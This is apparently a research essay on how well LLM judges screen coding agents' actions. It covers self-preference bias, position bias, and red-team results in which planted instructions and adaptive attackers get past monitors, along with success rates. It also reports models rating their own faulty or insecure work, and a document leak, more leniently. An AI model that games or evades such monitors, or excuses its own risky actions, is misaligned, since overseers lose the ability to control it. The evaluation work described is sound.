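Among actions the judge reviewed, the false-block rates for jobs and restarts were almost the same, so the overall difference came from the fixed rules. The judge's miss rates still ranged from 50% for jobs to 83% for artifacts, but the tasks may have differed in difficulty. The restart figure is also inflated because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, and each retry counted as another action.

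The mix of tasks also affects the earlier finding that the gate missed dangerous actions more often when they targeted a single object than when they targeted a broad group. Within job cancellation, the miss rate showed no clear trend as the wording of the target became broader (57%, 46% and 58%). Ji and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern arises partly because artifact tasks make up a larger share of the broader targets.

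### Languages and target groups in text

There is more evidence about judges of text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated chatbot requests and responses from English into five other languages and compared each judge's verdicts across all six. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the safety of regulated advice matched 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 87% of the time. Gemini rated one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe.

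GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, but only because it gave every response the same verdict. On violence and other overt harm, where its verdicts varied, the figure fell to 85%. These percentages don't show whether a judge was stricter in one language than in another, and some of the changes may be random, since there was no comparison with identical reruns. An evaluator of a gate could address both problems by reporting the direction of each change and running every version several times. Machine translation could also have altered the responses.

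Sachdeva and Boudol came closer to a formal test of invariance. Using 5,990 online comments that targeted 14 groups, they estimated whether each of nine models judged comments targeting a given group more strictly or more leniently than its overall severity predicted. Of the 126 estimates, 82 differed significantly from zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 even at the 10% significance level. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

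However, the expected verdicts came from human ratings. If the raters had underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a more accurate model would seem biased. Comparing comments that differ only in the group they target would avoid relying on those ratings, but the same insult can be more hateful towards one group than another. Tests of a gate that change only the operating system or the agent's name are less likely to have this problem, because neither normally affects what the user has authorized.

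## Preference for a model's own work and for position

A judge may be more lenient towards its own work or that of its model family, a bias called self-preference. This matters for gates because Claude Code and Codex each normally pair an agent with a judge from the same company.

A judge could allow more of its own model's actions than another model's for three reasons. The actions may really be safer, in which case the judge is right. The judge may recognize them as its own model's, from a name in the transcript or the writing style, and trust them more. Or the agent and the judge may tend to make the same mistakes. If an agent takes "clean up old branches" to include branches on the server, a judge built on the same model may read the request the same way. It would then allow the deletion even without knowing which model proposed it.

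Hiding the agent's identity would reduce favoritism, but a judge that shares the agent's blind spot would still make the same mistake. Correcting that requires a different judge model or better evidence.

### From recognition to controlled comparisons

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to prefer their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. When the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary falsely labeled as theirs on one of two collections of articles,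 but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

The models were much worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time, which is closer to what a gate's judge does. Only GPT-4 still had any real success, and it very rarely called any text its own.

The study had no independent measure of which summary was better, and a model that writes better summaries should prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

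Even that need not be favoritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at grading answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by having each judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question. Self-preference is the difference

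Δ = P(judge votes for its own bad answer) − P(judge votes for another model's bad answer).

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference. On the news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's, although GPT-5 labeled which summary was better.

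Self-preference can still matter despite the 89.6% figure, because the earlier methods counted every vote for the judge's own bad answer, including votes that came from ordinary error. Similarly, if a judge missed 20% of its own model's dangerous actions and 18% of comparable ones from other models, the control would account for 90% of the misses, but the judge would still be two percentage points more lenient towards its own model. The 89.6% is also an average, and the models differed widely. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such excess on mathematics.

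### Yes-or-no verdicts on code

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a gate in format. Twelve models each judged outputs from all twelve, one output and one yes-or-no question at a time. For programming problems, the question was whether the code would pass a particular test, and running the code gave the correct answer. To measure self-preference, the researchers divided the share of a judge's own failures that it wrongly passed by the average share for models outside its family.

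| Judge | Ratio on programming tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 16.57 to 24.58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.97 | 4.91 to 7.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.58 to 1.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.57 to 1.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.07 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a ratio of 20 even when its error rates are small, for example if it wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures. A gate's developer would need both rates as well as the ratio.

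Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to judge in general. They grouped cases by how accurately all twelve judges had handled them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. This rules out general difficulty as the main explanation, but these failures could still be harder for GPT-5 in particular to judge. When GPT-5 misinterprets a problem, it writes code that fits its misinterpretation. If it makes the same mistake as a judge, it will pass the code, even though the other eleven judges may easily catch the error.

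Some of their other findings are encouraging for gates. In tests with open-weight models, self-preference was much weaker when a judge ruled on single outputs than when it chose between two. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. But in a test on medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for questions about whether an answer did something wrong, which is the kind of question a gate's judge mostly has to answer.

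### A crossed design

Measuring self-preference at a gate requires at least two agents and two judges, with each judge ruling on both agents' actions. Suppose agent A and judge A use one model, and agent B and judge B use another. In this invented example, the judges miss the following shares of each agent's dangerous actions.

| | Agent A's actions | Agent B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20% | 12% |
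| Judge B | 15% | 17% |

Judge A misses 8 points more of its own model's dangerous actions than of the other model's. For judge B, the gap is 2 points. The average excess leniency towards a judge's own model is therefore

½ × [(20 − 12) + (17 − 15)] = 5 points.

Neither gap is a good measure by itself, because agent A's dangerous actions seem to be harder to catch. The two judges miss an average of 17.5% of them, compared with 14.5% of agent B's. This 3-point difference widens judge A's gap and narrows judge B's, so averaging the two gaps cancels it. A judge's overall severity cancels within each gap, because the gap compares two miss rates from the same judge.

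The design doesn't show how the excess divides between the judges. Their excesses add up to 10 points, which could mean 5 each, or 10 for judge A and none for judge B. Adding an unrelated judge C would help separate them. If judge C's miss rate were 3 points higher for agent A's dangerous actions than for agent B's, judges A and B would each have an excess of 5 points. If its miss rate were the same for both agents, judge A's excess would be 8 points and judge B's 2. This assumes that judge C has no preference between the two models, which is doubtful if its developer trained it on the output of one of them.

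The estimate also requires many cases. With 200 dangerous actions from each agent and independent verdicts, the 95% interval around the 5-point average would run from about 0 to 10 points. Having both judges rule on the same actions should narrow the interval somewhat, since judges tend to miss the same ones.

The evaluator should repeat the experiment with safe actions to find out whether the excess comes from a more lenient threshold or from a weaker ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. A judge with a more lenient threshold for its own model would also wrongly block fewer of that model's safe actions.

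### Swapping the authorship labels

The 5 points could come from favoritism or from shared blind spots. If agent A force-pushes because its model interprets "clean up the PR" as permission, judge A, which uses the same model, may allow the push for the same reason, while judge B blocks it. The miss rates would be the same if judge A had instead allowed the push because it recognized and trusted its own model's work.

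The evaluator can separate these explanations by keeping each action the same and changing only the author named in the transcript. If judge A's own excess is 5 points, the two explanations predict different miss rates.

| Real author | Author named to judge A | Misses under pure favoritism | Misses under a pure blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Agent A | 20% | 20% |
| Agent A | Agent B | 15% | 20% |
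| Agent B | Agent A | 17% | 12% |
| Agent B | Agent B | 12% | 12% |

The excess depends on the label if favoritism causes it, and on the real author if a shared blind spot does. Both together would give rates in between. The test is less clear if the judge recognizes its own model's style despite a false label, because favoritism would then also depend on the real author. Rewriting every command in a standard form would remove some of these stylistic cues.

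Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a label swap on material with no writing style, so the judges could not recognize a model by its wording. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing.

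Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted statistically for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was still not significant, but individual judges varied widely, so a particular judge may still favor its own selections.

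The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality either as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the real author made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for work labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for work labeled as another model's. When the team repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

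This is good evidence that a label alone can cause favoritism when there is no right answer. A judge deciding whether a command deletes the wrong files can check facts, so the label might influence it less, though vague permission for the command leaves more room for favoritism.

A developer could tell the judge to ignore who proposed an action, but removing that information is probably safer. Zhao and colleagues found that strict instructions to ignore citations stopped text judges from choosing a worse answer because it had citations, but the judges also began calling ties between answers that differed in quality. When one model call removed the citations before another compared the answers, the judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. Withholding the agent's prose, as Anthropic does, also removes much of the style by which a judge might recognize its own model, while OpenAI's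 reviewer still has those cues.

### When a model rates its own actions

*Beyond the Surface* (June 2025), which measured self-preference against the scores of three other models, listed agents' tasks for further research. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, have since asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code changes and computer actions, including ones the models had just produced.

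The experiment kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In another version, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it in the same response.

The researchers ran tests to find out which code changes worked. They then evaluated the models' ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. The models mainly became more generous in rating their faulty code.

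The effect extended to decisions about risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in a code repository that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code it had written when the format implied that it was the author. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

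AUROC dropped mainly when a model had produced the action and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. A shared blind spot can't explain the drop, because the same model judged the same action well in a new conversation. Poor formatting can't explain it either, because AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the formats that implied Sonnet had written it.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, which may conflict less than it seems to with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. Their shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 7-point scale. In the coding experiment, average ratings under different authorship statements typically stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale, or 5% of its range. A label effect only slightly weaker than the one on story elements could fit within that spread, and it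 would still be small compared with the effect of placing the action in the model's own turn.

Most gates can avoid the larger effect by giving the judge a new conversation and presenting the agent's actions for review. Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate reviewer. The risk is greater when a developer asks the agent itself whether its last action was safe, which takes less compute because the model has already processed the conversation. A test of that design needs to use actions the judging model has just produced, because saved actions from other models would probably not reveal the problem. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unknown.

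Letting the judge reason for longer does not reliably reduce its preference for its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found inconsistent results, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger reasoning budget.

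No published study of allow-or-block verdicts appears to have tested each judge on actions from every agent while also swapping the labels that identify which model proposed each action. Existing evidence makes it plausible that judges favor their own model's actions when screening, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many extra dangerous actions they would allow as a result.

### Which answer comes first

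Position bias is a change in verdict caused by the order in which a judge sees the material. When comparing two answers, a judge with this bias favors whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for this and eleven other biases by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the verdict stayed the same.

Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders. They define position bias as

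|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|.

Each answer appears first once, so the first position should win half the time when there are no ties. The reported bias, measured as the distance from one half, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's figure would mean that one position won 69% of the time.

That is probably too high, because it conflicts with another published figure. Qwen's verdicts did depend heavily on order, and reversing it changed the verdict on 18.9% of pairs. But even if every change favored the same position and there were no ties, that position would win 59.5% of the time, for a bias of 0.095. The reported figure is about twice that, so it may be the difference between the two positions' win rates. Ties could also have inflated it if they were counted as losses for the first answer.

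Two judges combined strong position bias with nearly perfect repeatability.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

Test-retest reliability here is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs. Repeatable verdicts can still be biased, so Norman and colleagues recommend that developers whose judge scores above 0.95 on this measure also check that its position bias is below 0.10.

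Order mattered more, on average, when the questions were harder. Reversing the order of the answers changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The researchers had turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so judges that reason first might behave differently.

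### Order effects with a single action

A judge that screens actions sees one proposed command, with no second answer to compare it with, so these figures don't apply to it directly. A model that strongly favors the first of two answers might still screen actions well. But the judge's prompt also contains policy rules, evidence and a conversation, and their order could affect the verdict.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that position bias also occurs when a judge scores one item at a time. Judges favored scores at certain positions in the list of options, and when a prompt asked about several criteria, their order changed the scores. A gate judge's decisions could likewise depend on whether its instructions mention "block" or "allow" first.

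The most relevant results come from *LPG* (2026), which tested guardrail models, judges that check material against a list of policy rules. Each model saw the rules in their original order, in reverse and at random. Average consistency between verdicts ranged from 65.7% for GuardReasoner-3B to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B-Think. The largest fall in accuracy was 7.4 points, for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically as a guardrail. Because accuracy fell so little, many of the changed verdicts must have gone from wrong to right. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The models also often kept an "unsafe" verdict after the researchers removed the rule that the material had broken, which suggests that they weren't really applying the listed rules.

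These are small models, and the judges in Claude Code and Codex may be much less sensitive to order. A developer could test this by shuffling the rules, but only where their order doesn't affect their meaning. Moving an exception away from its rule can change what the policy seems to require. The order of a conversation usually matters even more, because "don't push" followed by "go ahead and push" grants permission, while the reverse order withdraws it. It is safer to shuffle rules within the same tier, independent pieces of evidence such as the state of the repository and the owner of a server, and the two possible verdicts in the instructions.

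The most informative test for position bias moves the rule or fact that decides the case. In another invented example, an evaluator submits 200 dangerous actions twice, first with the decisive rule at the start of the list of rules and then with it at the end.

| | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Blocked both times | 150 |
| Blocked only with the rule first | 24 |
| Blocked only with the rule last | 6 |
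| Missed both times | 20 |

The judge misses 26 actions (13%) with the rule first and 44 (22%) with it last. It misses 24 actions only when the rule is last and 6 only when the rule is first. If order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time. As with other matched pairs, the evaluator should repeat each version several times. She should also test safe actions, because a prominent rule against deletion might cause more false blocks.

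To test a judge on long conversations, the evaluator can put varying amounts of unrelated work between the user's "don't push" and the proposed push. The judge should block the push every time. If it allows the push more often as the amount of work grows, while the user's message is still in its input, it is losing track of the instruction.

If order affects the verdicts, a gate could run the judge on several random orders and combine the results. Xu and colleagues found that a few random orders were enough to reduce the error for most models. At a gate, each extra run costs money and delays the agent, so a developer might prefer to choose the one order that works best and then measure its error rates on fresh cases.

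## Verdicts when someone tampers with the input

An attacker who plants instructions for an agent can also try to make the resulting action look acceptable to the judge. A judge's miss rate under attack depends on what the attacker knows about the system, how much work goes into each attack and how many attempts the attacker gets. Let *m*(*a*) be the judge's miss rate against attack method *a*. A test on *n* methods normally reports the average,

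Σ *m*(*a*) / *n*,

but an attacker who can find the best method in a set *A* faces a miss rate of

max *m*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*.

More knowledge, time or computing power makes *A* larger, and enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum. If a judge misses 7% of the attacks in a test, it will miss at least 7%, and possibly far more, when an attacker can choose among them.

### How altered text affects judges of text

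Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) tested four open judges on 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful. They first had a model rewrite the responses in new styles, which barely changed how people labeled them. They then altered the original responses in three ways meant to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place.

| Judge | Missed, unaltered | Missed, rewritten as a story | Missed, average of three attacks | Missed, worst of three attacks |
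|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 67% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 14% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 16% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 56% | 90% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on unaltered text and the highest under attack. Under two of the three alterations, it called all 100 responses safe. HarmBench had the lowest miss rate in the last column, at 24%, but this was partly because the attacks were not as strong as they could have been. A stronger version of one alteration raised its miss rate to 94%.

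Using 6,642 human labels, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance on responses from chatbots under attack. But people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges easily get right. A judge that was right on all of 900 plain refusals and half of 100 harder responses would be 95% accurate overall, but only 50% accurate if the refusals were left out. The judges also did badly without any attack. The HarmBench judge was right on only 45% of one chatbot's answers to unaltered requests, so tampering does not explain all of the low accuracy.

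One attack in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the scoring judge many chances to call a harmless response harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for these false alarms. Someone testing a gate can avoid this problem by checking the outcome with a program, for example one that records whether a secret file reached an outside server.

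These judges read the altered text directly. Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's judge, so an attacker has less control over what it reads, but planted text can still influence the commands the agent writes.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses attacks chosen in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt to how the system responded to the last one. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes a defense that screens agents' tool calls, warns that fixed tests can greatly overestimate robustness. A larger attacker budget made attacks noticeably more successful against earlier defenses but not against AttriGuard. The attacks that got past AttriGuard had goals that could pass for part of the user's task. Auto mode's judge has a similar weakness when it treats a vague request as permission.

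Even a fixed test's result changes when its designers update it. Gray Swan, a company that organizes public competitions to attack AI systems, maintains a benchmark of planted instructions. In July 2026, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8%, although some requests in the later test also went to an older model.

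The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model, shows how much a stronger attacker can matter. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a second attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The table gives attack success rates with Anthropic's input probes on. These probes scan incoming text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it.

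| Agent | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

These figures cover the agents and the probes but not a judge of actions. Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison, because in the first test Anthropic's servers passed most requests for the other three models to an older one. The success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 rose more than a hundredfold with the stronger attacker. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the earlier attacker and better against the stronger one, so the ranking of systems can depend on the attacker.

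Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because it had practiced on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and someone is more likely to notice them if they try repeatedly.

The earlier attacker succeeded in about 31 of its 8,000 attempts against Opus 5. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 22 scenarios, but it broke 11. Some scenarios were evidently much easier to break than others, so an evaluator can't use the average success rate per attempt to calculate the risk from many attempts.

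Extra attempts can also make an attacker seem to be learning when it isn't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested for this with an attacker that had ten turns and saw whether each earlier attempt had worked. In early experiments, the attacker did no better than ten independent repeats of its first attempt. A test of an adaptive attacker should therefore include plain repeats as a control. Improving the attacker's instructions beforehand with an automated system helped more, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

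Gates limit how often an agent can retry, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as one way to deter agents from gaming OpenAI's reviewer. But a per-session limit does not stop an attacker from planting the same text where many agents will read it. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of working in each session, and the sessions are independent, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 sessions.

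### Apollo Research's held-out set

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode. Apollo's own report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes three kinds of test: harmful actions inserted into records of real coding sessions, existing benchmarks, and adaptive attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

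Apollo then re-tested auto mode on a held-out set, which Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and held-out sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic did not publish a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If that rate was also 12% at first, there would initially have been 120 misses for every 1,000 attacks.

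| | Caught after hardening | Missed after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught before (880)** | 862 | 18 |
| **Missed before (120)** | 60 | 60 |

The new miss rate would be 78 in 1,000, or 7.8%. The combined figure of 7% may be lower because auto mode improved more on the attacks Anthropic had studied, or because of rounding. Ordinary variation between runs could explain all 18 new misses and a similar number of the 60 new catches, but not the net gain of 42.

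The held-out result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than teach the judge to recognize particular examples. But Anthropic produced both sets, probably by similar methods, so the result shows improvement on new attacks of a familiar kind, but not how the new judge would perform against someone who studied it and searched for what it still allowed. A held-out set also becomes less informative each time a developer uses its results to decide what to change next, even if the developer never sees the attacks.

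Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for the re-test. The judge could have caught half of its old misses simply by blocking more actions of every kind, so it is uncertain whether it improved at distinguishing actions that should be blocked from those that should not. The attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

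Apollo also asked whether a judge should step in when the agent writes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. The answer affects how an evaluator should count misses. For example, a judge might let an agent write a script that uploads passwords but block the command that runs it. An evaluator who scores single actions may count a miss, while one who scores outcomes will count a success. Apollo plans to repeat its tests when developers release new versions of their judges.

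### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test complete systems. Trajectory Labs planted instructions in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| System | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
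| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The earlier calculation for a judge that misses nothing also applies to an attacker who never succeeds. It gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 0.4% for 720 independent trials and about 4% for 72. The 4% figure is a better guide to new scenarios. Ten runs of one scenario show whether an attack that usually fails sometimes works, but little about whether a different attack would. If all ten runs of a scenario would always give the same result, the last nine add no information.

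The same problem affects the 5.83% result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which represents 42 successes in 720 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 8%. If attempts within each scenario always had the same result, it would be roughly 2% to 14%.

A planted instruction causes harm only if the agent follows it and the gate then fails to stop the action. If *h* is the share of attempts in which the agent would carry out the attack without a gate, and *m* is the share of those that the gate misses, the success rate is *h* × *m*. For the Claude models, *h* was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a gate that allowed every action would still have had a 14% chance of letting through no successful attacks. The result of zero successes is therefore encouraging for someone using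 the whole system, though it provides very little evidence about the judge.

The OpenAI result is more informative about a gate because many attacks succeeded without one. Successful attacks fell from 137 in 720 attempts to 42, about 31% as many. In OpenAI's own test, the reviewer missed only 0.7% of planted-instruction cases, but the two tests used different attacks. Auto-review mode also adds a sandbox as well as a reviewer, and some of the 42 attacks may have involved actions the reviewer never saw. The 31% is therefore a rough figure for the gate and may not be the reviewer's miss rate.

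The results may also have depended on which model the attacker used to develop the attacks. The attacker optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Such attacks can still work on other companies' models. When Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks from an earlier competition on 13 models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Still, an attacker who had developed attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, or against Opus 5 in auto mode, would probably have found weaknesses that this set missed. Later in August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample with an attack aimed at Opus 5 in auto mode.

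Trajectory Labs used the July 17 public versions of both products and its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply.

Trębacz and colleagues report that human testers and automated attackers found cases in which Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer, could be misled into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes but did not expect a system of this kind to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review's code is public, so outside researchers can test it, but attackers can also practice on a copy.

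### Measuring the judge's own contribution

A gate has more harmful actions to catch when agents are easier to hijack. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 reported tests of browser agents on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Agent | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
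| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

About 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, compared with one with auto mode. This is much stronger evidence that auto mode's safeguards stop attacks than the Trajectory Labs result, at least for attacks not designed to defeat them. But it doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because auto mode also includes the input probes. If the probes alone had stopped 400 of the 406 attacks, only about six would have been left for the judge to stop.

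An evaluator could separate the two by running every scenario with neither safeguard, with the probes alone, with the judge alone, and with both. If the judge alone let through 10% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the probes alone let through 5%, then both together would let through 0.5% if their failures were independent. A higher figure would mean that some attacks tend to defeat both. Anthropic describes the probes and the judge as independent layers because the probes check incoming data and the judge checks outgoing actions, but a single attack could be designed to get past both.

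The evaluator can test the judge with less work by saving the harmful actions from sessions in which an attack succeeded without safeguards, and submitting them directly to the judge with the rest of the session. The resulting miss rate doesn't depend on how often the agent resists attacks. To find out how quickly that rate rises as an attacker makes more attempts, the evaluator can let the attacker adapt to the judge's verdicts, and report the share of scenarios in which the judge has approved a harmful action after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The evaluator should also measure how often the same version of the judge blocks harmless actions.

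## Model judges compared with human reviewers

How good a judge needs to be depends on who would otherwise screen the agent's actions. In manual mode, that is the user. Anthropic argues for replacing routine approval because users approve almost every permission prompt, and usually approve dangerous commands too. It says the judge blocks far more of the same commands, and that in real use its sessions contain less serious harm than manually approved ones. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar argument for OpenAI's Auto-review, and add that frequent prompts drive users to switch to full access or write rules that let almost anything through.

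A controlled experiment supports the claims about dangerous commands. The approval rates and the comparison of real sessions are much weaker evidence.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release.

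Careful reviewers would approve nearly everything if most requests were safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, almost the same as someone who approves everything without reading it. Users refused 3%, which is probably more than the share of dangerous requests, and many of those refusals may have had nothing to do with safety.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than individual actions. They probably do, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, while few users care how an agent lists a folder.

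Users generally take an active role while an agent works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting is a form of oversight, though it can come too late to stop a deletion.

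Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these reports are accurate, an average approval rate understates the attention that risky requests receive.

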